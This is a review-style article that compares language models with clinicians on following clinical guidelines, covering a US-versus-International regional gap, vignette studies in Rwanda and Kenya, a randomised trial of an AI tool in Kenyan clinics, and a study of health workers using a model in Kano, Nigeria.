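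With the matching article, most of the Flash models nearly closed the 11-point gap, so their main problem was probably that they didn't know the international advice. If the gap existed only because that advice is harder to follow, for instance because it more often requires a risk calculation, they would still have done clearly worse on it with the text in front of them. The 5.4 points that remain on average must come largely from the other models, presumably including the two Flash Lite models, which had more trouble with long articles in the main test.

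The researchers also wrote 630 cases about American advice that BMJ had revised between December 2025 and September 2026. One was about a man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% cardiovascular risk, who qualified for medication only after the threshold fell from 10% to 7.5%. The models averaged 70.9% on these cases without help. They did better on this recently revised American advice than on the International versions, although the two tests used different cases.

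### The wrong edition

The researchers also gave the models the wrong article, such as the US edition for a patient in the United Kingdom. Scores fell sharply on both American and International cases, and every model did worse than it had with no guideline.

This shows that a hospital can steer a model towards local practice by supplying the local guideline. But it could also make the model's answers worse by connecting it to a respected foreign guideline. That mistake would be easy to make, since both editions have the same publisher and cover nearly the same topics. A clinician might also trust the answer more because it was based on a guideline.

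Even without the wrong article, some answers to International cases looked more local than they were. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models might mention NHS pathways, a 999 ambulance or Hartmann's solution, the British name for a common intravenous fluid, while applying criteria more typical of the United States. They don't report how often this happened. A British doctor who checks whether an answer "sounds British" would miss the error, and would need to check the threshold or the drug instead. Allens found something similar in law, when Gemini described an English case as involving an Australian airline and court.

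### Nine doctors and 200 American cases

The study also compared doctors' plans before and after they saw a model's advice. Nine board-certified primary care physicians, with a median of 11 years' experience since residency, divided 200 cases among themselves, with one physician per case. They first wrote a plan and could consult any standard reference, but not AI. They then saw a plan from Gemini 3 Flash, which had searched the web and combined four drafts, and could revise their own.

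The grader rated 50.5% of the doctors' plans as adherent before the doctors saw the AI's advice and 70.0% afterwards. The share rose most on cases that needed a specialist, from 30% to 60%. On ordinary clinic cases, it rose from 61% to 74%. The revised plan scored higher than the original in 51 cases and lower in 6.

The same grader passed 163 of the AI's 200 plans, or 81.5%, an expert gap of 31 points in the model's favour. Bergamaschi and colleagues say, with good reason, that the study doesn't show whether AI outperforms primary care physicians, although the scores alone suggest that the doctors would have done better by copying the AI. More than half of the cases needed hospital or specialist care, which isn't these doctors' usual work. Doctors also write short notes and spread tests over several visits, while a model can easily list every possible test, and the scoring penalises omissions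 more than unnecessary tests.

The doctors were sometimes right to disagree with the AI. For a woman with a suspected underactive thyroid, the AI recommended starting hormone treatment before any blood results came back. The doctor rejected that advice but accepted its suggestion to add a blood test missing from the original plan. The study had no group of doctors who revised their plans without AI, so part of the overall improvement may come from the doctors taking a second look.

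All 200 cases came from the US edition, so these results don't measure the regional gap. The rise from 50.5% to 70.0% shows how much the AI's advice improved plans by American standards. British doctors might gain less, since the AI would be wrong more often about British guidance and might lead them towards American criteria. To find out, researchers would have to test British doctors on the International versions, with and without the AI's advice.

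An earlier Google study comes closer to this. It compared AMIE, a medical system that could consult guidelines, with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases that reflected NICE and BMJ guidance. According to *BMJ Best Practice*, BMJ Group's article on clinical AI, specialists judged that AMIE's reasoning about managing the patients was no worse than the physicians'. This is evidence about the gap between models and experts under British guidance when the model can consult the guidelines.

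### Google's models and Google's grader

For the paired cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash found the differences, wrote the patients and reference answers, took the test, and graded all the answers, including its own. The researchers acknowledge that using Gemini throughout could bias the results.

They did compare the grader with the nine physicians, who rated the AI's 200 plans, and the scores matched 89% of the time. This figure is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions to fit those ratings, and the physicians had seen a score from an earlier version of the grader before giving their own. Most of the plans were also good, so giving every plan a 4 would have matched the physicians 79% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.67, almost the same as between the two lawyers in Curran and colleagues' study. The grader passed 13 of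 the 42 plans that the physicians marked down.

All of those plans were for American cases. Clinicians haven't yet checked the grader on the regional pairs, and specialists didn't review the pairs individually. The true gap could be larger than 11.1 points if the grader too readily accepts American-style plans for patients elsewhere. It could be smaller if Gemini misread the International articles when it wrote the reference answers. Such misreading seems less likely, since most of the Flash models nearly closed the gap once they had the International text.

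The study also leaves out the strongest models. Bergamaschi and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon to choose examples for the appendix but didn't test it, and they tested only Google's models. On the main American test, the unaided score rose from 71.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 83.1% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. A frontier model would probably do better on the International cases too, but its regional gap could be larger or smaller.

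### "International" is not a country

No single set of International guidelines applies to every patient outside the US. In the statin example, the International article follows NICE, but Diabetes on the Net, a website for clinicians, describes a third position. The European cardiology societies recommend lowering LDL cholesterol in people with type 2 diabetes at high or very high risk. A model could know the British rule and still give the wrong advice for Spain. The study reports one average for all the International cases, so a good score on British cases could hide a poor score on cases from a smaller country.

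Turning an international guideline into a national one may take a lot of work, as in Cyprus. In *BMJ Best Practice, peer review, and adapting guidance for Cyprus* (Walsh, Davies and Kyprianou, 2026), clinicians and BMJ staff describe how local specialists reviewed BMJ's content and adapted it to local practice. The team recorded every proposed change, including those it rejected. It changed the strength or direction of a recommendation only when new evidence supported the change. Where Cyprus lacked the resources to follow a recommendation, the team said so instead of weakening the recommendation. BMJ Group says a total of 90 guidelines, pathways and protocols specific to Cyprus are planned.

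Cyprus is a fairly rich country, and Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that both editions of BMJ Best Practice mainly reflect wealthy health systems. The 11-point gap is therefore weak evidence about places where a clinic may lack the recommended test or drug. Studies with clinicians in Rwanda and Kenya are more informative about such places.

### Guidelines from nine countries and regions

CPGBench covers more places but compares them less closely. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) present it in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions, including Canada, Germany, Japan and mainland China, and from two international organisations, then extracted 32,155 recommendations. For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor applies it to a patient. The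 researchers cut the conversation off just before the doctor applies the recommendation and had the tested model write the next reply. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply contained the recommendation.

Among the eight models tested, adherence ranged from 21.8% for Llama 3 8B to 63.2% for GPT-5. These rates probably understate how well the models can follow the guidelines, because a reply that sensibly asked the patient another question first would have failed, even if the right advice had come one message later.

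In a separate task, the models read the whole conversation and had to name the guideline behind the recommendation, which doesn't show whether they would follow it. Most models did best on guidelines from the United Kingdom, the United States and the World Health Organization (WHO). GPT-5 named 29.7% of the guidelines overall, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-R1, but it did worse than DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models on guidelines from mainland China. This suggests that a developer's home country can affect which guidelines a model can name, although the developer's location mattered less than language in Wang and Suresh's audit.

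The guidelines in this benchmark cover different subjects, so differences between countries can't be attributed to region alone. About 45% of the WHO's recommendations are on prevention, the field where the models' adherence was highest, while most of Australia's are on internal medicine. A model could therefore do better on the WHO's guidelines than on Australia's without knowing them any better. The paired cases avoid this problem because each patient appears under both sets of guidelines.

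Clinicians checked 1,500 of the conversations and found nearly all of them suitable for the test. But the clinicians were all licensed in China, read the conversations in Chinese translation, and were asked to judge clinical logic, not whether the details fitted the country. The checks therefore don't show whether a German doctor would find a conversation set in Germany realistic.

### When a doctor should depart from the guideline

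Both benchmarks treat the guideline's advice as the right answer, but good doctors sometimes depart from it, for example when a patient has several illnesses, can't get a certain test or doesn't want the treatment.

The woman with diabetes could be such a patient. According to Diabetes on the Net, NICE doesn't rule out a statin below the 10% threshold if the person has made an informed choice or if the calculator may underestimate their risk. The website also describes a study by Yan and colleagues, who used British medical records to examine statins in people with type 2 diabetes. They hoped their results would encourage clinicians to start more of these patients on statins.

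An English doctor might therefore explain the small benefit and possible side effects to her, and prescribe the statin because she wants it. A model that applied the American rule would also prescribe it, but without discussing it with her first. The test can catch the model's mistake, but a grader that looked mainly at whether the plan included a statin could also mark down the doctor.

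## Rwanda and Kenya: models against local clinicians on written cases

Two studies from 2026 tested models in a Rwandan village setting and a small Kenyan clinic setting with vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a case. In both, senior local doctors rated the models' advice well above the local clinicians'. These results may seem surprising, since the Gemini models did worse on International guidelines than on American ones, and less medical writing from places like these reaches the internet.

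These results are compatible with the 11-point gap between the American and International cases, because that gap was a difference between regions, while the studies in Rwanda and Kenya measured the difference between models and local clinicians.

### Questions from Rwandan health workers

Community health workers in Rwanda have narrow training but often provide the first care people get. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 of these workers in four districts to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Each recording was supposed to cover the patient's symptoms and history, what the health worker thought was wrong and what they had done about it. Local nurses rejected recordings that were inaudible, badly structured or too incomplete to answer, which left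 5,609 of 7,143, including 1,133 about malaria.

The researchers then recruited 14 general practitioners with two to five years' experience and six senior nurses with at least five. The clinicians answered the questions as if they worked for an advice service for health workers. The researchers put the same questions to five models: Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, an open model built for medicine.

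Six senior doctors rated the answers to a random sample of questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical guidelines, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. The final set had 506 questions, 401 in English translation and 105 in Kinyarwanda. In English, Gemini averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek 4.16 and Meditron 3.99. Every model scored higher than the clinicians on every criterion. Gemini's lead over the general practitioners averaged 0.83 points and ranged from 0.38 to 1.10 across the criteria. Gemini's lowest score on any topic was 4.32, on water and sanitation. The highest for either group of clinicians was 4.08, by the nurses on maternal and newborn health.

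Meditron's output in Kinyarwanda was unusable. On average, the other four models scored slightly lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, by 0.15 points, but they still scored higher than the clinicians. The questions differed between the two languages, but the researchers chose both sets at random, so this probably matters little.

A general practitioner's answer cost $5.43, a nurse's $3.80 and a model's less than half a cent. The models' Kinyarwanda answers cost about a quarter more than their English ones ($0.0044 against $0.0035) because the models split Kinyarwanda words into more pieces, and companies charge by the piece. Checking the models' answers would cost far more than producing them. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each asked one question every working day, checking every answer would cost more than $13 million a year, even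 at a tenth of what the study paid its raters.

### Cases from Kenyan nurses

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) did a similar study in Kenya, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. Six researchers worked on both, so the second study is not a fully independent check on the first.

In Kenya, 145 nurses from three counties wrote the cases. Fifty-one clinicians answered them by hand at a workshop, typically spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. The researchers excluded 231 low-quality or incomplete answers, which probably raised the clinicians' scores somewhat. They then sampled 507 cases from 12 areas of nursing, including child health, surgery and palliative care. The models were GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, a fairly small medical model from Google.

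Six family physicians, each with 10 to 16 years' experience in Kenya, rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. They worked in pairs, and when two ratings differed by one point, the lower one counted. The table shows the average ratings. Higher is always better, so a high rating for omissions means little was missing.

| Criterion | Clinicians | Five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
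| Omission of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Expert-level knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Alignment with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Understanding of the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
| Severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Clear communication | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| Irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
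| Regional, cultural and resource factors | 4.33 | up to 4.86 |
| Avoidance of demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The gaps are very large for a five-point scale. On six of the 11 criteria, even the lowest-rated model led the Kenyan clinicians by more than Gemini's largest lead over the Rwandan general practitioners. The clinicians' low rating for guidelines fits earlier research, cited in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), in which Kenyan health workers often departed from national guidelines, for example by prescribing too many antibiotics or missing a patient's other illnesses.

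### The rating for regional context

Local clinicians trailed o3 even on regional, cultural and resource factors, where they should have the greatest advantage. This was their second-best criterion, and the gap was only 0.53 points, compared with 1.86 on guidelines.

Mwaniki and colleagues give o3 the highest rating for contextual relevance, 4.86, in their results section, but their abstract lists this criterion among three on which o3 did not lead. The two statements probably come from different calculations. The 4.86 is a plain average, whereas the abstract seems to refer to a statistical analysis that adjusts for differences between the panels of raters and compares the odds of a good rating. Another model could come out slightly ahead of o3 in that analysis. The discrepancy leaves unclear which model was best, but it doesn't suggest that the clinicians were ahead.

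The same analysis estimated that the clinicians had a more than 90% chance of scoring at least 4 for regional context, which makes them look better than the averages do. Much of the 0.53-point gap may therefore come from a minority of their answers that scored poorly.

A high rating is also limited evidence of local knowledge. The raters could judge whether an answer suited a typical Kenyan clinic, but they couldn't check whether the nurse's own clinic had the recommended drug. A doctor who leaves out a blood test because few clinics can do it may even lose marks. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that such sensible adjustments may explain some of the clinicians' low scores.

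In both studies, local nurses and health workers also wrote the cases. They based them on patients like those they see and decided which details mattered, and reviewers then removed cases that left out too much. Writing a case draws on much of the tacit knowledge that Polanyi described, such as recognising at the bedside that a child looks seriously ill. The results show that models can give good advice once somebody has supplied that information, which is a narrower ability than managing the patient.

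### Early-career doctors and a "professor"

Mwaniki and colleagues call the Kenyan clinicians nurses and clinical officers in their introduction, but identify all 51 as medical graduates in their methods section. The difference matters because clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship, provide most of Kenya's primary care. The medical graduates in the study were more highly qualified than clinical officers, but 27 had less than a year's experience. Nine had between one and seven years and one had more than 20. The article doesn't give the experience of the other 14. An established clinical officer may well have seen far more patients than most of the graduates in the study.

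The researchers chose these doctors because early-career doctors often supervise nurses in public clinics. The doctors are a reasonable sample of the people a Kenyan nurse might ask, but they are not the country's best experts in primary care.

The models and the doctors also received different instructions. The prompt described each model as "a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya" and instructed it to use local guidelines where appropriate and give advice that suited a community nurse. These instructions matched two of the rating criteria, alignment with guidelines and attention to local conditions. The doctors were asked to answer as if advising a nurse, and at a workshop they received a general outline that included a case summary, investigations and treatment, but they did not see the criteria. Telling a model that it is a professor may well make its answer more thorough, though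 it adds no knowledge, and the same instruction might have had that effect on a junior doctor.

Mwaniki and colleagues say they didn't intend the two tasks to be equivalent. The doctors were giving practical supervision and could assume the nurse knew the basics, while the models were supposed to show the most they could do. This is a fair warning, but the models' prompt also asked for advice a nurse could use, so the tasks were less different than this description suggests.

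Inexperience can't explain the Rwandan result as easily, since the clinicians there had at least two years' experience. But they weren't specialists either, and older research suggests that this can matter a lot. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, combined 83 studies of diagnosis by AI models, 17 of which included physicians. Non-expert physicians were practically level with the models, at 0.6 percentage points more accurate, while expert physicians were 15.8 points more accurate. Most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the researchers judged three quarters of the studies to be at high risk of bias, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models. Still, the same generation of models looks much better when compared only with non-experts.

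A similar pattern appears when doctors get help from a model. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, the share of correct treatment decisions rose with a model's support from 60% to 85% for non-specialists and from 67% to 83% for junior specialists. Expert specialists did not improve significantly, probably because they had less room to.

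### How much length explains

The Kenyan clinicians' answers had a median length of 100 words. The models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Suppose a nurse asks about a three-day-old baby who has a fever and has stopped feeding. A doctor might reply that the baby probably has a serious infection and needs a first dose of antibiotics and immediate transfer to hospital. A model might give the same advice and add that the nurse should check the baby's blood sugar and keep the baby warm on the way. The raters would probably mark the doctor down for omissions, even if the nurse would have done both things anyway. They might also mark the doctor down on guidelines, knowledge and possible harm, because one missing step can count against an answer on all four criteria. The 11 ratings are therefore not independent.

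The scores suggest that this happened to some extent. The Kenyan clinicians scored worst on omissions, where the researchers estimate they had an 11% chance of getting at least a 4. In Rwanda, the general practitioners averaged 3.38 for omissions but 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content. Rutunda and colleagues thought the raters had preferred the models' structured, comprehensive answers to the clinicians' shorter ones.

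But the raters did not simply reward length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote almost three times as much as DeepSeek-R1, yet the five models in Kenya scored within about half a point of each other on nearly every criterion. The raters also didn't find the models' answers padded, since they rated them about the same as the clinicians' for irrelevant content in Kenya and better in Rwanda. And the Kenyan clinicians averaged only 2.99 for showing that they had understood the question, which a doctor can do in 100 words.

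However, the ratings for irrelevant content don't measure whether a nurse could use it. The doctors who gave them were judging relevance and had time to read everything. At 200 words a minute, Gemini's typical answer takes about five minutes to read, which is a long time for a nurse who is treating a baby.

A long answer can also include the right diagnosis without presenting it as the main one. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared models with physicians in writing ward-round records for patients with poisoning. DeepSeek scored 4.98 out of 5 for listing and distinguishing possible diagnoses, but the physicians did significantly better at stating the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to put the correct diagnosis among the alternatives instead of first. A model that does this could score very well on avoiding omissions and still leave a nurse unsure what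 to treat.

Answer length probably explains a good part of the gap in omissions and some of the gaps in guidelines and possible harm, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a lead this large. A better test would limit the models to about 100 words or ask the doctors for full written plans, and have the raters check each answer for the few steps that matter most.

### Who set the standard

In Kenya, the raters were clearly more senior than most of the doctors they judged. But in Rwanda, the raters needed at least three years' experience and the general practitioners had two to five, so some raters may have been no more experienced than the doctors they judged.

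The Rwandan raters also saw all six answers to a question together, so a short human answer next to five long ones could have looked worse than it would have alone. Rutunda and colleagues don't mention hiding the source of the answers. The Kenyan researchers hid it, but they accept that some raters may have guessed it from the length and style.

The Kenyan raters often disagreed with each other. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 across criteria for the clinicians' answers and never exceeded 0.40 for the models' answers. Agreement was low partly because scores were high. When nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5, small differences greatly reduce measured agreement. Random disagreement would mostly average out over some 500 cases and could hardly produce a gap of nearly two points. A preference that all the raters shared, most obviously for length and tidy structure,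 could contribute to such a gap.

Other doctors seem to have similar preferences. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, asked 52 physicians, 13 of them in Africa, to rank answers to patients' questions from Reddit. In 78% of comparisons, the physicians preferred GPT-4's answer to the one a verified physician had posted. The models' answers ranked higher in every region and at every level of experience, though some groups had only one or a few people. More experienced raters would therefore not necessarily have favoured the clinicians. But the physicians ranked answers by preference, so the survey can't show whether the models' advice was more often correct.

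In both African studies, senior doctors marked the answers but didn't write any, so neither study shows that models beat the best local experts. Kenyan family physicians found little to criticise in o3's advice, rating it above 4.7 on average, and this is good evidence that it came close to their standard. They might have scored lower themselves, since spotting a missing step in someone else's plan is easier than remembering every step in 15 minutes. To find out, the researchers could have had some family physicians answer the cases and others rate the answers blind.

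Most health workers can't ask a family physician. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Rwandan clinicians were imitating a hypothetical advice service, so in practice many of the health workers would have to decide alone. For them, advice as good as a junior doctor's would be an improvement if they followed it and it helped the patient. Only studies in working clinics can show whether that happens.

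### African exam questions

The Rwandan and Kenyan studies had no matching American cases, so they can't show whether the models did worse in Africa than they would have in the United States. An older test, *AfriMed-QA*, gives a rough idea. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) collected 15,275 medical questions from 621 contributors in 16 African countries and tested 30 models. GPT-4o scored highest on the 3,910 expert multiple-choice questions, with 79%. It scored 8.9 percentage points lower on these than on questions from the American medical licensing exam, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.6 points lower.

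This gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two exams rather than a lack of African medical knowledge. One of the published African questions is about a woman with HIV, muscle weakness and a high level of a muscle enzyme, and the answer, polymyositis, would be the same outside Africa. The models also did better on questions that mentioned an African place than on the other African questions, perhaps because trainees had written most of them and made them easier. The African questions are also mostly West African. According to *AfriMed-QA* (Asiedu, 2025), a later Google Research article with the same title, more than half of the expert questions came from Nigeria.

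Olatunji and colleagues also had people rate answers to patients' questions without knowing whether a model or a clinician had written them. The raters preferred the models' answers, as in the later studies, and found them more complete than the clinicians' shorter ones.

Asiedu reports that Google has since used AfriMed-QA to help train MedGemma, one of the five models in the Kenyan study. All five models had similar ratings, so this training gave MedGemma no obvious advantage, though it may have made up for MedGemma's smaller size.

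More recent results suggest a small difference between the exams remains. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that give a probability for each answer without writing any text. The main score measures how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.92–0.95 on AfriMed-QA and 0.92–0.99 on the American exam, and three of the four did slightly worse on the African questions. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, so they don't show how much the gap has changed since 2024.

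Language made a much bigger difference. Accuracy on the same 1,089 medical questions fell by 20 to 39 percentage points when they were in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, instead of English. One model went from 93% to 54%. The models also did worse in Swahili, with separation scores of 0.85–0.96, compared with 0.98–0.99 in English. Swahili is widely spoken in Kenya, but Mwaniki and colleagues didn't test it.

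These losses look far worse than the 0.15-point drop in Kinyarwanda, but the tests are hard to compare. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, while a written answer with one mistake may still get a 4. The four newer models also answer without reasoning first, which may lower their scores more in a language they handle less well. Even so, the small drop in Rwanda does not reliably show how models would do in other African languages.

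## Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria: what happens when clinicians use a model

A model's written advice can improve care only if a clinician sees it in time, follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Even then, the patient may not do better. Studies in Kenya and Nigeria have tested whether such advice improves care in working clinics. In both countries, doctors who read the clinic records preferred those written with a model's help, but measures closer to the patient showed little or no benefit.

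### A randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

The trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) ran from April to July 2025 in 16 clinics operated by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. The trial had much the same team as the Kenyan vignette study by Mwaniki and colleagues, with nine researchers working on both.

In this cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use an AI tool and 51 to work without it, so each officer's patients formed one cluster. They didn't randomise individual patients because a clinician who learns something from the tool with one patient may use it with the next. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The researchers assumed that 9,000 patients would provide about as much information as 6,000 randomised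 individually.

The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o, one of the models that had outscored general practitioners on the Rwandan vignettes. It read what the clinical officer typed into the patient's record and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. It was instructed to follow Kenyan national treatment guidelines. Clinicians could ignore its advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

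Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the odds of failure could plausibly have been anywhere from 45% lower with the tool to 8% higher. The researchers estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

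The tool's group had slightly more treatment failures but a lower adjusted risk, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool's group but only 9% in the other. If its patients were more likely than average to have treatment failures whoever saw them, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted figure is therefore the better one to use, but it is weak evidence of a benefit because even the direction of the result depends on the adjustment.

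The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect, since the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. Its results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one. The reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths to the tool, but these numbers are too small to rule out rare harms.

### Better notes and ignored alerts

The tool had a clearer effect on the records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times as high for the clinical note and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

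Some of this improvement may be only in the written records, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into them. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. But the intervals for these results are wide, running from 0.48 to 1.55 for the odds ratio of correct antibiotic use.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of those, the clinician must have followed the advice only partly or not at all. A stronger model might give better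 advice, but that alone would not make clinicians use it.

### Why an earlier study found fewer errors

Penda had already tested nearly the same tool with OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

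In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history than clinicians without it, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

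The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. The earlier study's figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error. In the later trial, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. Most of what physicians mark as errors evidently doesn't lead to treatment failure within two weeks, perhaps because many of these patients would have recovered anyway or because the error was missing advice.

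By a rough calculation, the benefit to patients might be small. If treatment errors caused every failure and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, or by two to three patients per 1,000. The trial probably would not have detected that drop, which is well within its range of 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more.

In *Editor's Pick*, commentators at the University of California, San Francisco, suggest that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the earlier study's results. A high baseline doesn't necessarily inflate a percentage reduction, but it does increase the number of errors that the tool appears to prevent. Penda's estimate of almost 29,000 treatment errors avoided per year depends on the 57% baseline error rate. With a stricter definition of an error, the same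 13% reduction would give a much smaller number. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.22 to 0.29.

In the earlier study, Penda also pushed clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, when it gave them training but little encouragement, treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached individuals and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The 13% reduction was measured over the next seven weeks. The later trial added no such incentives.

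The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in almost the same clinics. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before it warned them, and the share of their visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If the trial assigned clinicians to groups without regard to their earlier groups, about half of its control clinicians would already have used the tool for months. They may have kept some of what they had learned, which would make the tool's effect look smaller.

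### Fitting the tool to the clinic

Penda had done a lot to adapt the model to local conditions before the trial. It gave the model a summary of relevant guidelines, information about its clinics and examples of what should count as red, yellow or green. Early versions called for tests the clinics didn't have and for details of patients' histories that clinicians there don't normally collect. Penda corrected these problems after clinicians complained.

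Other problems came from how clinicians work. Penda first considered having the model respond when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it. Penda therefore had the tool respond as soon as the clinician finished a section of the record. This still didn't help clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had collected the drugs, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Penda learned all this by testing the tool with clinicians and watching them at work, and could not have learned it from national guidelines.

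### Two opinions on the same patient in Kano

The Kenyan studies had no second doctor who examined the patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, added one at two private outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. For each patient, the study had four steps:

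1. The health worker talked to the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently, and treated them.
4. After seeing any test results, the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which came after the model's advice.

The patients received only the physician's treatment, so the study measures the quality of the plans, not patient outcomes. The person judging the plans had met the patient, which is a major advantage of the study.

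The health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of their plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. They said the model helped them provide better care for 95% of the patients. The physicians saw much less improvement. For the 450 patients whose plans they rated in properly random order, they found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. Missing medication became less common, falling 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

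Abaluck and colleagues also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients who had relevant symptoms and met the age and sex criteria. The table compares the results with the tests each plan had ordered. "Without" means the patient tested negative or had no relevant symptoms.

| Tests ordered for patients | Original plan | Revised plan | Physician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
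| With malaria (15) | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Without malaria (560) | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| With a urinary tract infection (15) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Without one (339) | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| With anaemia (49) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Without anaemia (400) | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The model's advice reduced unnecessary malaria tests but increased the other two kinds, and hardly any of the extra tests found a sick patient. The one malaria case that was lost was missed because the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug, although the model had advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment.

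The table also shows that the physicians were an imperfect standard. They ordered a test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, and they missed more malaria cases than the health workers did. Moving a plan closer to the physician's therefore did not always improve it. The laboratory results don't depend on the physician's opinion, and they show no clear improvement either.

### Readers and treating physicians disagree

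Three academic physicians from Kano also reviewed the plans for 59 patients, two per case. They had the notes and test results but had not met the patients. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. The physicians who treated these patients found errors in 93% of the original plans and less than 4 points fewer in the revised ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Their 93% is so high partly because the researchers chose mostly patients whose original plans these physicians had judged especially harmful, or whose plans they thought had changed a lot.

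High blood pressure seems to account for much of the disagreement between the academic and treating physicians. The model often prompted health workers to deal with it, and the academics gave more credit for this. They had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, but the treating physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

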